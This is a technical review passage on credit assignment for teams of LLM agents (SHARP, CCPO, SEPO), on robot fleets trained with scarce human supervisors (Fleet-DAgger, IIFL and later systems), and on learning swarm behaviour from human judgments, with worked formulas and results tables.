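Computing a contribution requires the scores that the answers rejected by the router would have received. One solution is to predict those scores and correct the predictions using the scores that are observed. Because the router picks some answers more often than others, the standard correction divides each observed error by the probability that the router would pick that answer. If the router picks an answer 2% of the time, the correction multiplies that answer's error by 50 when it is picked.

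Ben-Gal and Tong measured the effect with three agents built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, which solved primary-school maths problems from GSM8K. When they graded every answer offline, the exact contribution after 150 updates was about half as noisy as shared reward. The corrected estimate was 15.4 times as noisy as shared reward, because by then the router rarely picked some of the agents.

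Their analysis divides the noise of any contribution signal into three parts:

$$\text{noise}=\text{floor}+\mathbb E\bigl[\|\psi_i\|^2(\beta-B^\star)^2\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[\|\psi_i\|^2\zeta^2\bigr]$$

No signal of this form can go below the floor. The middle term grows with the distance between the baseline β and the best possible baseline $B^\star$. The last term comes from random error ζ in the signal. Shared reward has a baseline of zero, and its ζ is the randomness of the router's pick. The corrected estimate has a much better baseline, but in this experiment its ζ added many times more than the better baseline removed.

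This led them to a hybrid signal that leaves out the division when calculating the baseline. It predicts an answer's score from the share of other answers to the same question that reached the same number. The hybrid is a less faithful estimate of the contribution, but it still gives the right average direction, with 73% of the noise of shared reward.

Mistakes in the predicted scores do not bias the update if the baseline leaves out the agent's own work. Training programs often sample several attempts at a question and compare them, and then the baseline has to leave out all of the agent's attempts. In 40 small simulated systems, leaving out only the attempt being evaluated caused a median error of 17% of the size of the correct gradient.

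### Three agents and nine agents

Lower noise did not help the three-agent team. Ben-Gal and Tong trained it for 500 updates with each signal, using seven random seeds, and tested the agents on 1,319 problems. Before training, the agents solved between 51% and 61% of them. Shared reward raised average accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, the hybrid by 3.3 and the corrected estimate by 3.4. The differences between signals were within the variation between seeds. In one hybrid run, an agent's accuracy fell to 22%. All four of their preregistered predictions about training failed.

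They expected credit to matter more in larger teams, where shared reward is noisier. With a router that picks at random, the corrected estimate had 41% of the noise of shared reward in a team of three, 15% in a team of six and 9% in a team of nine. These figures are for one of the roles and were measured before training. Picking at random also solves the problem with the division, because every answer has a one-in-nine chance of being picked.

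The nine-agent experiment compared the three signals within each team. Three agents stayed untrained. The other six filled two roles, with three copies of each. In each role, one copy learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the contribution signal. All three copies saw the same questions and the same rewards, so a lucky or unlucky team could not favour any signal. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

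| Learning rate | Teams | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Contribution signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 5 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | 5 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | 5 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |
| 0.00004 | 3 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 |
| 0.00008 | 3 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 |

At the three lowest learning rates, which formed the registered test, the contribution signal beat shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). Training with the contribution signal also held up better at larger steps. At a learning rate of 0.00002, four of the ten copies trained with shared reward lost more than five points, compared with none of those trained with the contribution signal. This is expected in theory, because the largest step that still improves the policy on average is inversely proportional to the mean squared size of the update. With each signal at its own best learning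 rate, the contribution signal gained 5.5 points more than shared reward, though the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20.

The contribution signal outscored winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, which is not a clear win (p = 0.071). The random router removed winner-take-all's bias, so the experiment shows the benefit of low noise but doesn't test how much harm that bias does. The nine agents also never saw each other's answers. An agent's effect on the others would be harder to estimate in a team that plans and works together.

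### Planners, workers, thinkers and solvers

Two other methods from 2026 are for language model agents that do build on each other's work. Both compare the team's result with the result after removing one agent. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, in which a planner splits a question into subtasks and hands them to workers that search the web or run code. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents CCPO, in which a "thinker" writes out its reasoning and a "solver" uses it to answer. The paper also presents SEPO, which asks the two agents to rate themselves and each other.

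| Method | Credit for the helper | Credit for the other agent | Shared weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | Worker: team's score minus the score with the worker's output masked | Planner: average of the workers' positive credits | Yes, with a different prompt for each role |
| CCPO | Thinker: team's score minus the solver's score alone | Solver: a mixture of the team's score and its own score alone | No |
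| SEPO | Thinker: team's score, adjusted by the ratings | Solver: the same | No |

All three pass their signals to optimisers in the style of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several attempts at each question, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The division partly undoes the advantage of a low-noise signal, because it scales small differences back up. When Ben-Gal and Tong added the division to their hybrid signal, its noise rose from 73% to 192% of the noise in shared reward. Their main results therefore do not apply directly to SHARP, CCPO or SEPO.

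Standardising also needs care when roles earn rewards on different scales. Suppose one role's signals are 0 and 1 and another's are 0 and 0.1. If the program standardises all four together, the second role's signals become −0.65 and −0.42, so the update discourages even that role's better attempt. SHARP avoids this by standardising each role separately.

### SHARP: one model in every role

SHARP is the closest of these methods to the subject of a shared policy, because one set of weights plays the planner and all the workers. Its name refers to the Shapley value, but what it computes for a worker is a difference reward:

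$$\text{credit}_m=R-R^{\setminus m}$$

R is 1 if the team's final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and $R^{\setminus m}$ is the score after masking worker m's output. In one example, the planner asks a worker to look up a 1931 population share. The worker finds 92% and the team answers correctly. With the worker's reply masked, the planner guesses 85% from memory and gets it wrong, so the worker's credit is $1 - 0 = 1$.

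The worker's total reward is 0.9 times the shared reward plus 0.9 times this credit, plus a small bonus for valid use of tools. Leaving the bonus aside, that comes to

$$0.9R+0.9\,(R-R^{\setminus m})=1.8\,\bigl(R-\tfrac12R^{\setminus m}\bigr)$$

This is the shared reward with half of the masked score as a baseline. The factor of 1.8 makes little difference, since GRPO's division removes it. The baseline can be biased if other agents wrote messages after reading worker m's reply and the masked version keeps those messages, because $R^{\setminus m}$ then still depends partly on what the worker wrote.

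The planner's credit is harder to justify. If the planner could have answered without help, the workers' credits are zero and the planner gets only the shared reward. If it needed a worker, it also gets a bonus. The planner therefore earns more for a right answer when it needed help, which could encourage it to rely on workers unnecessarily. The results show no sign of this, since the trained team used fewer tokens per question (about 8,300, down from 9,100).

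The most informative comparison is with MATPO, an earlier method that trains a planner and workers on the same base model, Qwen3-8B, but gives every agent the shared reward.

| Test | MATPO, shared reward | SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 30.81 | 32.56 |

The gain is 1.75 points on average and almost zero on FRAMES. The abstract of *Who Deserves the Reward?* reports a 14.05% improvement over multi-agent methods, but that is a relative improvement over the mean of four systems, one of them untrained. The relative improvement over MATPO alone is 5.7%. The 3.76-point lead on MuSiQue, the only one of these tests whose questions were also used for training, amounts to about eight of the 200 test questions.

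Crediting only the planner brought MuSiQue accuracy to 47.60, crediting only the workers brought it to 48.00, and crediting both brought it to 50.76. Because the planner and workers share weights, updating either one also changes the other. This may be one reason the two gains don't simply add up, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from better teamwork.

Masking a worker usually did not change the outcome, so more than 80% of workers had zero credit. After training with SHARP, 13.0% of workers had positive credit, up from 11.0% in the untrained team, and the share with negative credit fell from 5.5% to 4.4%.

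A worker can receive negative credit for a correct reply. One question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker replied, correctly, that no formal parties existed at the time, and the team's answer said so. With the reply masked, the planner guessed "Democratic-Republican". *Who Deserves the Reward?* classes this worker as harmful, which under its formula means that the guess scored 1 and the accurate answer scored 0. The credit calculation worked as intended, but the answer key was wrong.

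### CCPO and SEPO: small gains and frequent exceptions

To measure the thinker's credit, CCPO has the solver answer the same question again without seeing the thinker's reasoning. This is a valid baseline because the second answer does not depend on what the thinker wrote. The solver's credit can't be measured the same way, since removing the solver would leave no answer. Its reward instead combines the team's score with the score it gets alone, and the team's score counts for more when the thinker has been useful in the past. The solver is therefore also training to work without the thinker.

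Li and colleagues trained pairs of agents on competition maths problems. With GRPO, CCPO scored higher than shared reward on the MATH500 test for all four base models.

| Base model | MATH500: shared reward | MATH500: CCPO | AMC23: shared reward | AMC23: CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
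| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

MATH500 has 500 problems, so the gains there amount to 5 to 11 problems. AMC23 has only 40, and CCPO's results there range from 15 points better to 12.5 points worse. Each figure comes from a single training run. CCPO also used more computation, because the solver answers every question a second time.

The thinker may not have earned much credit. When Li and colleagues removed it from three of the trained pairs, accuracy on MATH500 fell by only 1.4 to 4.6 points. The thinker's credit was zero on most questions because the solver would have got the same result alone.

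SEPO needs no second answer. The two agents' ratings of themselves and each other give each agent a weight w between 0 and 1 for its share of the responsibility, and the program compares w with the agent's average weight over the other attempts at the question. The reward is then

$$r_i=\begin{cases}+1+0.2\,(w_i-\bar w_i) & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -1-0.2\,(w_i-\bar w_i) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

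An agent with more responsibility than usual gets slightly more credit for a right answer and slightly more blame for a wrong one. Li and colleagues keep this adjustment small so that the reward depends mainly on correctness. But if the optimiser standardises rewards as GRPO does, the adjustment does not stay small when all the attempts at a question are right. Rewards of 1.02 and 0.98 then become +1 and −1, the same values a right and a wrong answer would get, so the update depends entirely on how the agents judged each other.

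They tested SEPO with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO, and concluded that both CCPO and SEPO outperform shared reward with GSPO. The averages over their five tests are more mixed. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, CCPO beat shared reward by 0.3 points and SEPO trailed it by 1.0. For OLMo 3 7B, CCPO trailed shared reward by 0.5 points and SEPO beat it by 0.2. In single runs, differences of this size could easily be chance.

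### The cost of credit in larger teams

Contribution signals should help most in large teams, where they also require the most computation. SHARP's masking raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The masked versions can run in parallel, but each worker still needs its own. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), the company Moonshot has reported up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.6 system. Masking each of 300 sub-agents in turn would add 300 evaluations to every attempt at a task.

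One way to save is to evaluate only some of the agents. SHARP can compute credit for a random fraction of the workers and give the rest zero, and accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 47.00 to 50.76 as that fraction went from none to all. Ben-Gal and Tong derive a better rule than choosing at random. If the program has a cheap estimate of every contribution and can afford to check some of them exactly, it should check each one with a probability of

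$$p\;\propto\;\|\psi_i\|\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+\eta^2}{c}}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here η is the error of the cheap estimate, σ² is the variance of the exact check and c is its cost. A contribution deserves a check if it would move the parameters a long way, if the estimate is likely to be wrong, or if the check is cheap. When σ is zero, an estimate with twice the error should get twice as many checks.

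The rule depends on the size of the errors, which nobody knows in advance, so they used a fifth of the budget on random checks to learn where the errors were. On recorded data from the three-agent team, with a budget for checking a quarter of the cases, the remaining error was 24% of what evenly spread checks would have left. They have not used the rule in training.

Another way to limit computation is to assign credit to larger units. Among the 84 works that Zhang collected up to May 2026, 23 apply the training signal to individual agents, 10 to roles, and two to single messages. One of those two estimates what would have happened without the message. When agents share a policy, assigning credit by role takes less computation than assigning it by agent, but it cannot show which of several agents with the same prompt made a mistake.

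## Robot fleets with several human supervisors, from 2022 on

Credit assignment is rarely a problem in a robot fleet, because the robots do separate jobs. Human attention is scarce, though, since a few people may have to look after a hundred robots. By 2022, Amazon, Waymo, Zoox and other companies already had remote staff who took over robots in trouble. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal treatment of several people training several robots with one policy in *Fleet-DAgger*. They call the problem interactive fleet learning.

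In their model, M supervisors look after N robots, with M much smaller than N. The robots all run the same policy on separate copies of one task, though they may start in different situations. A supervisor can help only one robot at a time, and a robot can have only one supervisor at a time. The supervisor can either steer the robot by remote control or carry out a "hard reset", such as standing a fallen robot back on its feet. A robot that needs a hard reset stays idle until a supervisor arrives.

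The model also assumes that all supervisors would take the same action in the same situation, that they understand every robot's situation perfectly, and that they lose no time switching between robots. Real supervisors need a moment to work out why a robot has stopped, so a real team would get less done than the model predicts.

### One round of Fleet-DAgger

Fleet-DAgger is a family of methods for assigning supervisors to robots. "DAgger" stands for dataset aggregation, a method that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. It collects a teacher's corrections in the situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to, which a teacher's flawless demonstrations would never include. At each time step, Fleet-DAgger does the following:

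1. The program gives every robot a priority score, based on its situation and the current policy.
2. Supervisors who are partway through a reset or have only just taken control stay where they are. A minimum length for each intervention stops them from jumping back and forth.
3. Each free supervisor goes to the robot with the highest score that has no help yet. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.
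4. Robots with a supervisor at the controls carry out that person's actions, and robots without one follow the shared policy. The program adds each situation and the supervisor's action to a common dataset.
5. The program trains the policy to imitate all the human actions collected so far, and every robot uses the updated policy from then on.

The members of the family differ only in how they score the robots. Hoque and colleagues recommend C.U.R., which stands for constraint, uncertainty and risk. It gives priority first to robots that need a reset, then to robots in unfamiliar situations, then to robots likely to need a reset soon. To detect unfamiliar situations, the program trains several networks on different samples of the data and measures how much their chosen actions differ. A separate network estimates the risk.

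When one robot has fallen over, another is in an unfamiliar situation, and one supervisor is free, C.U.R. sends the supervisor to the fallen robot. An older rule that ranks uncertainty first sends the supervisor to the other robot. Resetting the fallen robot gets it working again, but resets don't go into the dataset, so the policy learns nothing from them. C.U.R. therefore ignores fallen robots at the start of training and uses all the supervisors' time for remote control.

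### Return on human effort

A fleet can complete many tasks simply because people are steering most of the robots. Hoque and colleagues therefore score a fleet by its return on human effort:

$$\text{ROHE}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\sum_{t}\sum_{i} r_{i,t}}{1+\sum_{t}h_t}\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is robot i's reward at step t, usually 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and $h_t$ is the number of robots receiving a supervisor's help at that step. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when no robot is receiving help.

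Suppose eight robots with two supervisors complete 120 tasks using 29 units of help. One unit is one robot helped for a hundred time steps. The return is (2/8) × 120/(1 + 29) = 1. If a better policy completes the same 120 tasks with 14 units of help, the return rises to (2/8) × 120/15 = 2.

If the company hires two more supervisors and nothing else changes, the return also rises to 2, because (4/8) × 120/30 = 2. With the factor M/N, the formula divides the average reward per robot by the average time each supervisor spends helping, so adding idle supervisors raises the return. A company that pays supervisors for the whole shift would need a different measure.

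### A hundred simulated robots and four real arms

In their main experiments, Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots and ten supervisors, which were fully trained programs, for 10,000 time steps. The robots were all humanoids that had to walk in one task, four-legged robots that had to walk in another, and hands that had to turn a cube in the third. In all three, the robots completed their task more times during training under C.U.R. than under the other rules, and the return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives.

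They then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps with no help except resets. The table gives the number of tasks the whole fleet completed.

| How the program assigned help during training | Humanoid | Four-legged robot | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets only, no further teaching | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| At random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertain robots first, then resets | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
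| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| The supervisor program controlling every robot | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

The random rule used about as much human time as C.U.R., so comparing them shows the effect of choosing which robots to help. That choice made the final policy little better on the humanoid, and on the hand the random rule produced the better policy. Hoque and colleagues note that on a task as hard as the hand's, resetting a robot mostly gives it another chance to drop the cube. Those resets also took time without producing new training examples, which may be why the random rule did better there.

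They also varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. On the walking tasks, a single supervisor spent almost all their time on resets, because robots fell faster than one person could pick them up. The robots completed more tasks with more supervisors, but 25 supervisors did about as well as 50, and the return on human effort was highest with 10.

In the physical experiment, two of the researchers supervised four robot arms at two sites half a mile apart. The arms pushed cubes to target positions. C.U.R. again performed best, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the margin was small because risk is harder to estimate from camera images and because a person often has several equally good pushes to choose from. If a supervisor sometimes pushes the cube left first and sometimes up first, the networks' outputs vary and the program records uncertainty, even though the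 robot needs no help.

### Steering left or right of an obstacle

The same problem is more serious when supervisors have different habits. Suppose a robot faces an obstacle, and half of the corrections steer left (−1) while the other half steer right (+1). Training commonly minimises the average squared difference between the policy's action and the supervisor's. If the policy always steers left, that average is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. If it goes straight (0), the average is 1. Training therefore produces a policy that drives straight into the obstacle.

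Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *IIFL*, dropped the assumption that supervisors are interchangeable. Their method, Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning, trains an energy-based model, which takes a situation s and a possible action a and returns a number E(s, a) called the energy. Low energy means that the action suits the situation. The energies determine the probability of each action:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{-E(s,a)}}{Z(s)}$$

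Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Steering left and steering right can both have low energy while going straight has high energy, so the model can represent both turns.

To train the model, the program compares each recorded human action with eight alternatives it generates, and adjusts the network to make the human action the most probable of the nine. With a single alternative, this would be the Bradley–Terry formula with the negative energy, −E, as the reward. To choose an action, the robot starts from random candidates and moves them towards lower energy in 100 small steps.

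Datta and colleagues illustrated the method with a simulated maze. A program gave 100 demonstrations, passing above or below an obstacle at random. Wind, which was absent from the demonstrations, then blew across the corridor beyond the obstacle. A policy trained in the usual way never got past the obstacle, because the upward and downward movements cancelled out. An energy-based model trained without corrections got past it, but the wind pushed the robot to the edge of the corridor and it could not get back. After training with corrections, the energy-based model reached the goal in all 100 trials.

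### Measuring uncertainty when two answers are right

With an energy-based model, differences between chosen actions are no longer a sign of uncertainty. Two models may both have learned that left and right are equally good, and one may happen to pick left while the other picks right. The program therefore needs to compare the models' whole distributions of actions. Datta and colleagues train two models on different samples of the data and use the Jeffreys divergence, which adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) in both directions:

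$$D_J(\pi_1\|\pi_2)=D_{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_2)+D_{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_1)$$

Calculating it directly would require Z(s), a sum over every possible action. Datta and colleagues show that the two Z terms cancel:

$$D_J=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_1}\bigl[E_2(s,a)-E_1(s,a)\bigr]+\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_2}\bigl[E_1(s,a)-E_2(s,a)\bigr]$$

The first Kullback–Leibler term contains $-\ln Z_1+\ln Z_2$ and the second contains $-\ln Z_2+\ln Z_1$, so only the energies remain. The program can estimate both averages by sampling actions from each model.

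Suppose the only actions are left and right. If both models give each action an energy of 0, the divergence is 0, whichever action each model picks. Suppose instead that the first model gives left an energy of 0 and right an energy of 2, and the second does the reverse. The first model then picks left 88% of the time, and the second picks right just as often. Each average is 2 × (0.88 − 0.12), or about 1.52, so the divergence is about 3.05 and the robot gets a high priority.

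In a check on 1,000 situations, the divergence correlated at 0.69 with the distance between the robot's action and the expert's. Averaging over every pair of five models raised the correlation to 0.80 but took 2.6 times as long.

### Tests with supervisors who differed

Datta and colleagues tested the method with 100 simulated arms that had to stack one cube on another. The ten supervisor programs were in four groups, each gripping the cube at a different angle. The new method completed 26.7 stacks on average, compared with 7.0 for the earlier fleet method. That is 3.8 times as many, which they report as a success rate "2.8 times higher". With randomly assigned supervisors, the energy-based model completed no stacks.

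The policy did not change while the supervisors were helping in that experiment. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle a mixture of styles and send help to the right robots, but it does not show that the method can learn from conflicting corrections as they come in.

The physical experiment did include such learning. Two of the researchers supervised four arms that each had to push a cube past a square obstacle to the opposite side. When both routes were equally long, one supervisor always chose the clockwise route and the other the anticlockwise one. The table shows averages over three trials of 150 steps.

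| Method | Can keep both routes | Learns from corrections | Goals reached | Hard resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | No | No | 2.0 | 51.0 |
| Earlier fleet method | No | Yes | 7.0 | 47.3 |
| Energy-based imitation | Yes | No | 20.3 | 35.3 |
| Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning | Yes | Yes | 36.3 | 37.0 |

Switching to an energy-based model helped more than adding corrections. Even without corrections, the energy-based model reached almost three times as many goals as the earlier fleet method did with them. Some of the gain from corrections came directly from the supervisors, because the count includes goals that a robot reached while a supervisor was steering. The return on human effort was 0.71, about 5.5 times the earlier method's 0.13 (Datta and colleagues report this as 4.5 times higher).

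The method needs far more computation than the earlier one. A training step took 18 times as long, choosing actions 82 times as long, and estimating uncertainty 340 times as long. For 100 robots on one graphics processor, choosing actions took about half a second and estimating uncertainty about one second. That is fast enough for pushing a cube one step at a time, but too slow for a robot that needs a new decision many times a second.

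Diffusion policies can also choose among several routes. They refine random noise into an action over several steps, and different starting noise can lead to different routes. *Diffusion Policy for Interactive Fleet Learning with Scalable Human Supervision* (Shen, 2026) used one on the simulated hand from Hoque and colleagues' benchmark. Shen's method decides which robots need help using the diffusion loss, which measures how badly the network removes noise. The diffusion policy succeeded more often than the benchmark's usual simpler network. Adjusting the threshold for requesting help based on actual outcomes also made better use of the limited supervision.

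### Predicting when a person would step in

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, a system for robots that do many tasks with one policy. Its world model, a network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show next, generates 20 possible futures from the current images, and two detectors check them. One detects situations like those in which people intervened before, and the other detects situations unlike anything in the data. When either gives a warning, a person starts to watch and decides whether to take over. The detectors become less sensitive on tasks where the robot rarely needs help, because a threshold that suits one task may cause constant false alarms on another.

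Liu and colleagues tested the system on 12 simulated and 10 real tasks. People watched everything in the first round and only responded to warnings in the next two. The policy's success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on real robots, and with help the system succeeded more than 95% of the time. People also needed to intervene less over the rounds.

The program labels the moments before each intervention as failures, so the first detector learns from the operators what counts as a failure. A nervous operator would therefore teach it to warn more often than a relaxed one would, and the whole fleet would share that detector. On five simulated tasks, the combined warnings matched one operator's interventions between 45% and 99% of the time. Five operators took part in the study, but Liu and colleagues left the effect of differences between operators to future work.

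### When corrections stop helping

By 2026, researchers were training much larger policies on fleets of physical robots. *SOP* (2026) describes a system that trains one policy for several tasks, including folding cloth and restocking groceries. The paper reports that performance rises almost in proportion to the number of robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, which builds on that system, Wang and colleagues assigned four of their 16 robots to grocery tasks and three to each of four longer tasks: making tea, making juice, making cocktails and packing shoes. Each online method ran for four hours, which gave about 60 robot-hours of new data.

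Data from an attempt typically reached the training program 41 seconds after the attempt ended, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach the robots. A correction to one robot could therefore affect all 16 within minutes.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with HG-DAgger, in which people watch the robots and take over when they see fit, and the policy imitates what they do. The researchers scored grocery tasks 1 for success and 0 for failure. On the long tasks, they scored each step separately and gave half marks for a step that needed a second try, so the 95% average is not purely the share of tasks completed.

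| Training | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| *Learning while Deploying*, before going online | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| *Learning while Deploying*, after going online | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

HG-DAgger helped little on the long tasks, and on the tea task it scored 0.60, slightly below the 0.64 of the policy it started from. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because people's corrections are inconsistent and cover too few situations. Their policy generates actions from noise, much like a diffusion policy, and can represent both a left and a right action, so averaging the two cannot be the whole explanation.

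Their own method treats a correction as ordinary experience. A critic uses the final outcomes of many attempts to estimate how likely each action is to lead to success. If a supervisor's awkward grip makes pouring harder later on, the critic can learn to rate that grip low, whereas HG-DAgger would imitate it. Teachers' corrections can thus be evaluated by their results, much as the game score allowed with the Pac-Man teachers. Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the 60 hours people spent steering, so it is unknown how much improvement came from each hour of human effort.

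*Learning from Fleet Experience* gives more evidence that correction has limits. In its first stage, human corrections raised average success on five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%. But on the three hardest tasks, correcting a single robot could leave the policy worse than it started, possibly because it learned one operator's habits and one workstation's peculiarities. Adding robots helped at first, but progress then levelled off on phone charging and phone packaging, and larger fleets did worse on stool assembly. This may be because the operators could no longer watch every robot properly.

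The operators' own skill may also have limited the policy's performance. Six of them did the same tasks by remote control and succeeded about 81% of the time on average, almost exactly the rate that the policy reached by imitating corrections. The rates differed on some tasks, such as phone charging, where the operators succeeded 72% of the time and the policy 60%.

In the second stage, the fleet learned from its own successful attempts, without further corrections, and the average success rate rose to 97.3%. With only eight robots, however, the policy became worse on stool assembly and phone packaging, perhaps because the fleet had too few successful attempts to learn from. People still had to label the attempts, reset the scene and watch for danger.

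### Which supervisors disagreed

In these studies, only Datta and colleagues deliberately varied the supervisors and measured the effect. Hoque and colleagues assumed that all supervisors act alike, Shen compared types of network rather than types of supervisor, and Wang and colleagues blamed variation between corrections but did not test that explanation.

Even in Datta and colleagues' experiments, the supervisors wanted the same result. Both routes round the obstacle led to the goal, and the method assumes that every supervisor acts almost optimally. The warehouse's safety officer and shift manager have a conflict of values because they disagree about the result itself. An energy-based model that learned from both could assign low energy to both stopping and driving on at the same crossing. The robots would then stop or drive on at random, which neither supervisor asked for.

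## People and AI models judging how a team or swarm behaves, from 2023 on

In a fleet, a supervisor's correction applies to one robot, but when robots work as a team, a judge often sees only the joint result, such as twenty robots gathered in a circle or a salad delivered late. The training program then has to turn the judge's opinion of that result into a training signal for each agent. Since 2023, researchers have tried using judgments of whole teams, ratings of individual agents, written advice and demonstrations by groups of people. In several of these studies, the judge was a program.

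### Sorting pictures of swarm behaviour

In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) used a person's judgment to find out what a swarm can do. Their 24 simulated robots all ran the same controller, which in the simplest case consisted of four numbers: the left and right wheel speeds when the robot's one sensor detected another robot, and the two speeds when it didn't. The robots' collective behavior is hard to predict from these numbers. One setting makes them chase each other in a circle, and another makes them scatter.

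The program ran each controller for 1,200 time steps and turned the last 160 into a small picture of the robots' tracks. For a small share of the pictures, a person chose which known behaviour each one showed, or opened a new class for it. The person never said which behaviour was better. A neural network then learned to place each picture at a point in a five-dimensional space, with pictures of the same class close together. It learned from triples that contained a picture a, another picture p of the same class and a picture n of a different class. Its training error for a triple was

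$$\max\bigl(0,\;\|a-p\|-\|a-n\|+m\bigr)$$

where m is the extra distance the network should keep between classes. With m = 1, a triple with distances of 1 and 3 has no error, and one with distances of 1 and 1.5 has an error of 0.5. A few labels yield many triples. If a person sorts 20 pictures into two classes of ten, the program can form 20 × 9 × 10 = 1,800 of them.

An evolutionary search then favoured controllers whose pictures were far from those of earlier controllers. With one sensor per robot, it found 6.0 distinct behaviours on average, compared with 5.8 for an earlier method that described behaviour with five formulas chosen by experts. With two sensors per robot, it found 6.1, compared with 5.1 for the earlier method.

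The human labels probably account for only a small part of this gain. For robots with two sensors, the network placed 72.1% of test triples correctly before it had any human labels. Adding labels and a filter that removed unpromising controllers raised this to 74.3%, but Mattson and Brown did not measure the two effects separately. The search also missed a rare behaviour, a ring of robots with a dent in it, which turned up once among 160 random samples.

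Credit assignment was unnecessary because the search kept or discarded a controller as a whole, as with the evolved teams of clones.

### Showing a swarm where to end up

A person who knows the desired result can show it. In *Show me what you want*, Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) designed controllers for 20 small wheeled robots using a program that had to infer the goal from five examples of where the robots should be at the end of a mission.

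The program described each arrangement by the robots' distances from landmarks, such as a black circle on the floor or the nearest other robot. It converted a distance x in an arena of diameter d to $10^{-2x/d}$, which is 1 at the landmark, 0.1 half a diameter away and 0.01 a full diameter away. It then sorted the numbers for each landmark from the nearest robot to the farthest. A demonstration therefore showed how many robots should be near the black circle, but not which ones.

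The program then repeated two steps 50 times. First, it chose weights for these numbers that distinguished the demonstrated arrangements from those its own controllers had produced, and used the weighted sum as a reward. Second, it designed a new controller for that reward in simulation and added the result to the comparison.

In simulations of four missions, swarms from Gharbi and colleagues' method did about as well as swarms from two methods that were given the true objective. Gharbi and colleagues do not present this as an equal comparison, because their method used 50 times as many simulation runs as the others. All three methods did worse on physical robots.

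The inferred goals did not always match the intended ones. In one mission, the robots had to spread out while avoiding three black areas, but the learned weights rewarded some robots being near those areas. The swarms still performed satisfactorily, apart from two outliers. In an arena with a different layout, the same weights might lead robots into the areas they should avoid.

### What a comparison of two teams can reveal

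In most work on teams, the judge compares two recordings of the whole team. Suppose the team's reward is a sum of separate rewards. If $x_i$ is what agent i observed and did in recording σ, and $r_i(x_i)$ is its reward, then

$$R(\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(x_i)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts the judge's choice from the difference between the two recordings' totals.

Adding a constant c to agent 1's reward and subtracting it from agent 2's leaves every R, and so every predicted comparison, unchanged. No number of team comparisons can therefore reveal the right value of c. The unknown constant does little harm when episodes have a fixed length, because adding a constant to an agent's reward doesn't change which of its actions is best. But it makes the agents' scores incomparable, so a score of 5 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2 doesn't show that agent 2 was lazy.

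The ambiguity is worse when the recordings lack variety. Imagine two robots that either both work or both idle, and a judge who prefers the working pair 88% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2. All of these reward functions fit the judge's choices equally well:

| Robot 1's reward for working | Robot 2's reward for working | Lead of the working pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
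| 5 | −3 | 2 |

Idling earns 0 in every row. If the program trained each robot on its own reward, robot 2 would learn to idle from the last row.

Using a single reward function g for both robots removes this problem. The lead is then 2 × (g(work) − g(idle)) = 2, so each robot must get exactly 1 more for working than for idling.

Suppose two functions g and g′ fit all the comparisons equally well, and let h be the difference between them. The sum of $h(x_i)$ over the agents must then be the same for any two recordings that the judge compares. If two recordings differ only in that one agent did x in the first and y in the second, then h(x) = h(y). If enough such pairs link all the behaviours, h must be constant. Switching from g to g′ then changes every agent's score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of the agents unchanged.

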